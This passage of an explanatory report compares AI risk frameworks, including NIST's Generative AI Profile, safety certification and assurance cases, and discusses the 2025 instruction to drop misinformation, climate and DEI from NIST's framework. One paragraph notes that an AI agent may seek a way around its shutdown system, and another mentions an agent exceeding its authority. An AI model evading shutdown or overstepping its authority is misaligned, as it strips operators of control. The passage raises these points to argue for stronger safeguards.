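Safety certification has nine "absent" marks, more than any other column, but the choice of rows makes it look narrower than it is. NIST names its risks by their outcome, object or source, and none of the fifteen is physical injury as such. On NIST's list, a child's overdose would fall under both confabulation, because the assistant gave a false dose, and human-AI configuration, because the parent trusted it. It might also count as a value chain problem, because the model is rented. Under IEC 61508, engineers would start from the child's injury and consider every way it could happen, including human error and foreseeable misuse.

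As expected, certification is therefore strong on physical harm from specified functions, but this depends on being able to specify the function. The pharmacy can specify its table of maximum doses but not the assistant's conversation. Under DO-178C, every function must come from a requirement, which would rule out an agent that exceeded its authority if anyone could list everything the agent should and shouldn't do.

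Certification can also help with human control, because industrial plants have long used separate systems to shut down dangerous equipment. But unlike a reactor, an AI agent may look for a way around its shutdown system. NIST, NSA and CISA tell companies to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, so an agent's shutdown system needs protection from the agent as well as from ordinary faults.

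An assurance case covers the risks named in its top claim, so the last column is the most flexible and the least informative. A reviewer could accept all the evidence for the pharmacy chain's claim about doses and learn nothing about privacy or hateful language. The chain could instead claim that the assistant is acceptable in all fifteen respects, but it would then need evidence for each, including social effects that nobody can measure well. Outsiders can also decide what a case must cover, as Britain did for accidents on offshore platforms.

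### The instruction to remove three subjects

Political decisions can also change what a framework covers. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI framework, as NIST confirms on its website. These subjects roughly match the table's rows on information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias.

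The instruction names the main framework, not the Generative AI Profile. If NIST also applied it to the profile, the change could affect the 118 of 212 suggested actions that carry at least one of the three labels. NIST could keep most of these actions under other labels, since tracing a picture's origin, for example, is useful whether or not a fake is called misinformation.

The plan presents the change as a way to protect free speech. People disagree about what counts as misinformation, so if a government guide encourages companies to reduce it, they may suppress lawful opinions to be safe. The guide is voluntary, but customers and public agencies may expect companies to follow it. Supporters can also argue that hiring and climate policy belong in laws passed by elected politicians, not in a technical guide to AI.

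The argument against removing terms such as "bias" from a list of risks is that the harms would remain. NIST's examples include a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market, and image generators that show too few women as doctors and judges. NIST also warns that models may perform worse in some languages. If the pharmacy's assistant made more dosing mistakes in Spanish than in English, that would be a safety problem as well as a bias. A team using a list that no longer mentioned bias might test only in English.

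The free speech argument is partly valid for misinformation, but defining misinformation more narrowly would address much of it. A company can block invented medical facts without taking a side in a political dispute. Free speech concerns hardly apply to energy use. NIST cited an estimate that training one language model could emit about as much carbon as 300 round-trip flights between San Francisco and New York. It also noted that there was no agreed method for making such estimates, which is a reason to improve the measurement rather than drop the subject.

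Policy had shaped the list from the start, as NIST wrote the Generative AI Profile under President Biden's 2023 order. The 2025 plan directed NIST to remove three subjects, which narrowed its coverage of social harms. The plan also led to NIST's 2026 workshop on AI incidents, which widened its work on misuse and malfunction.
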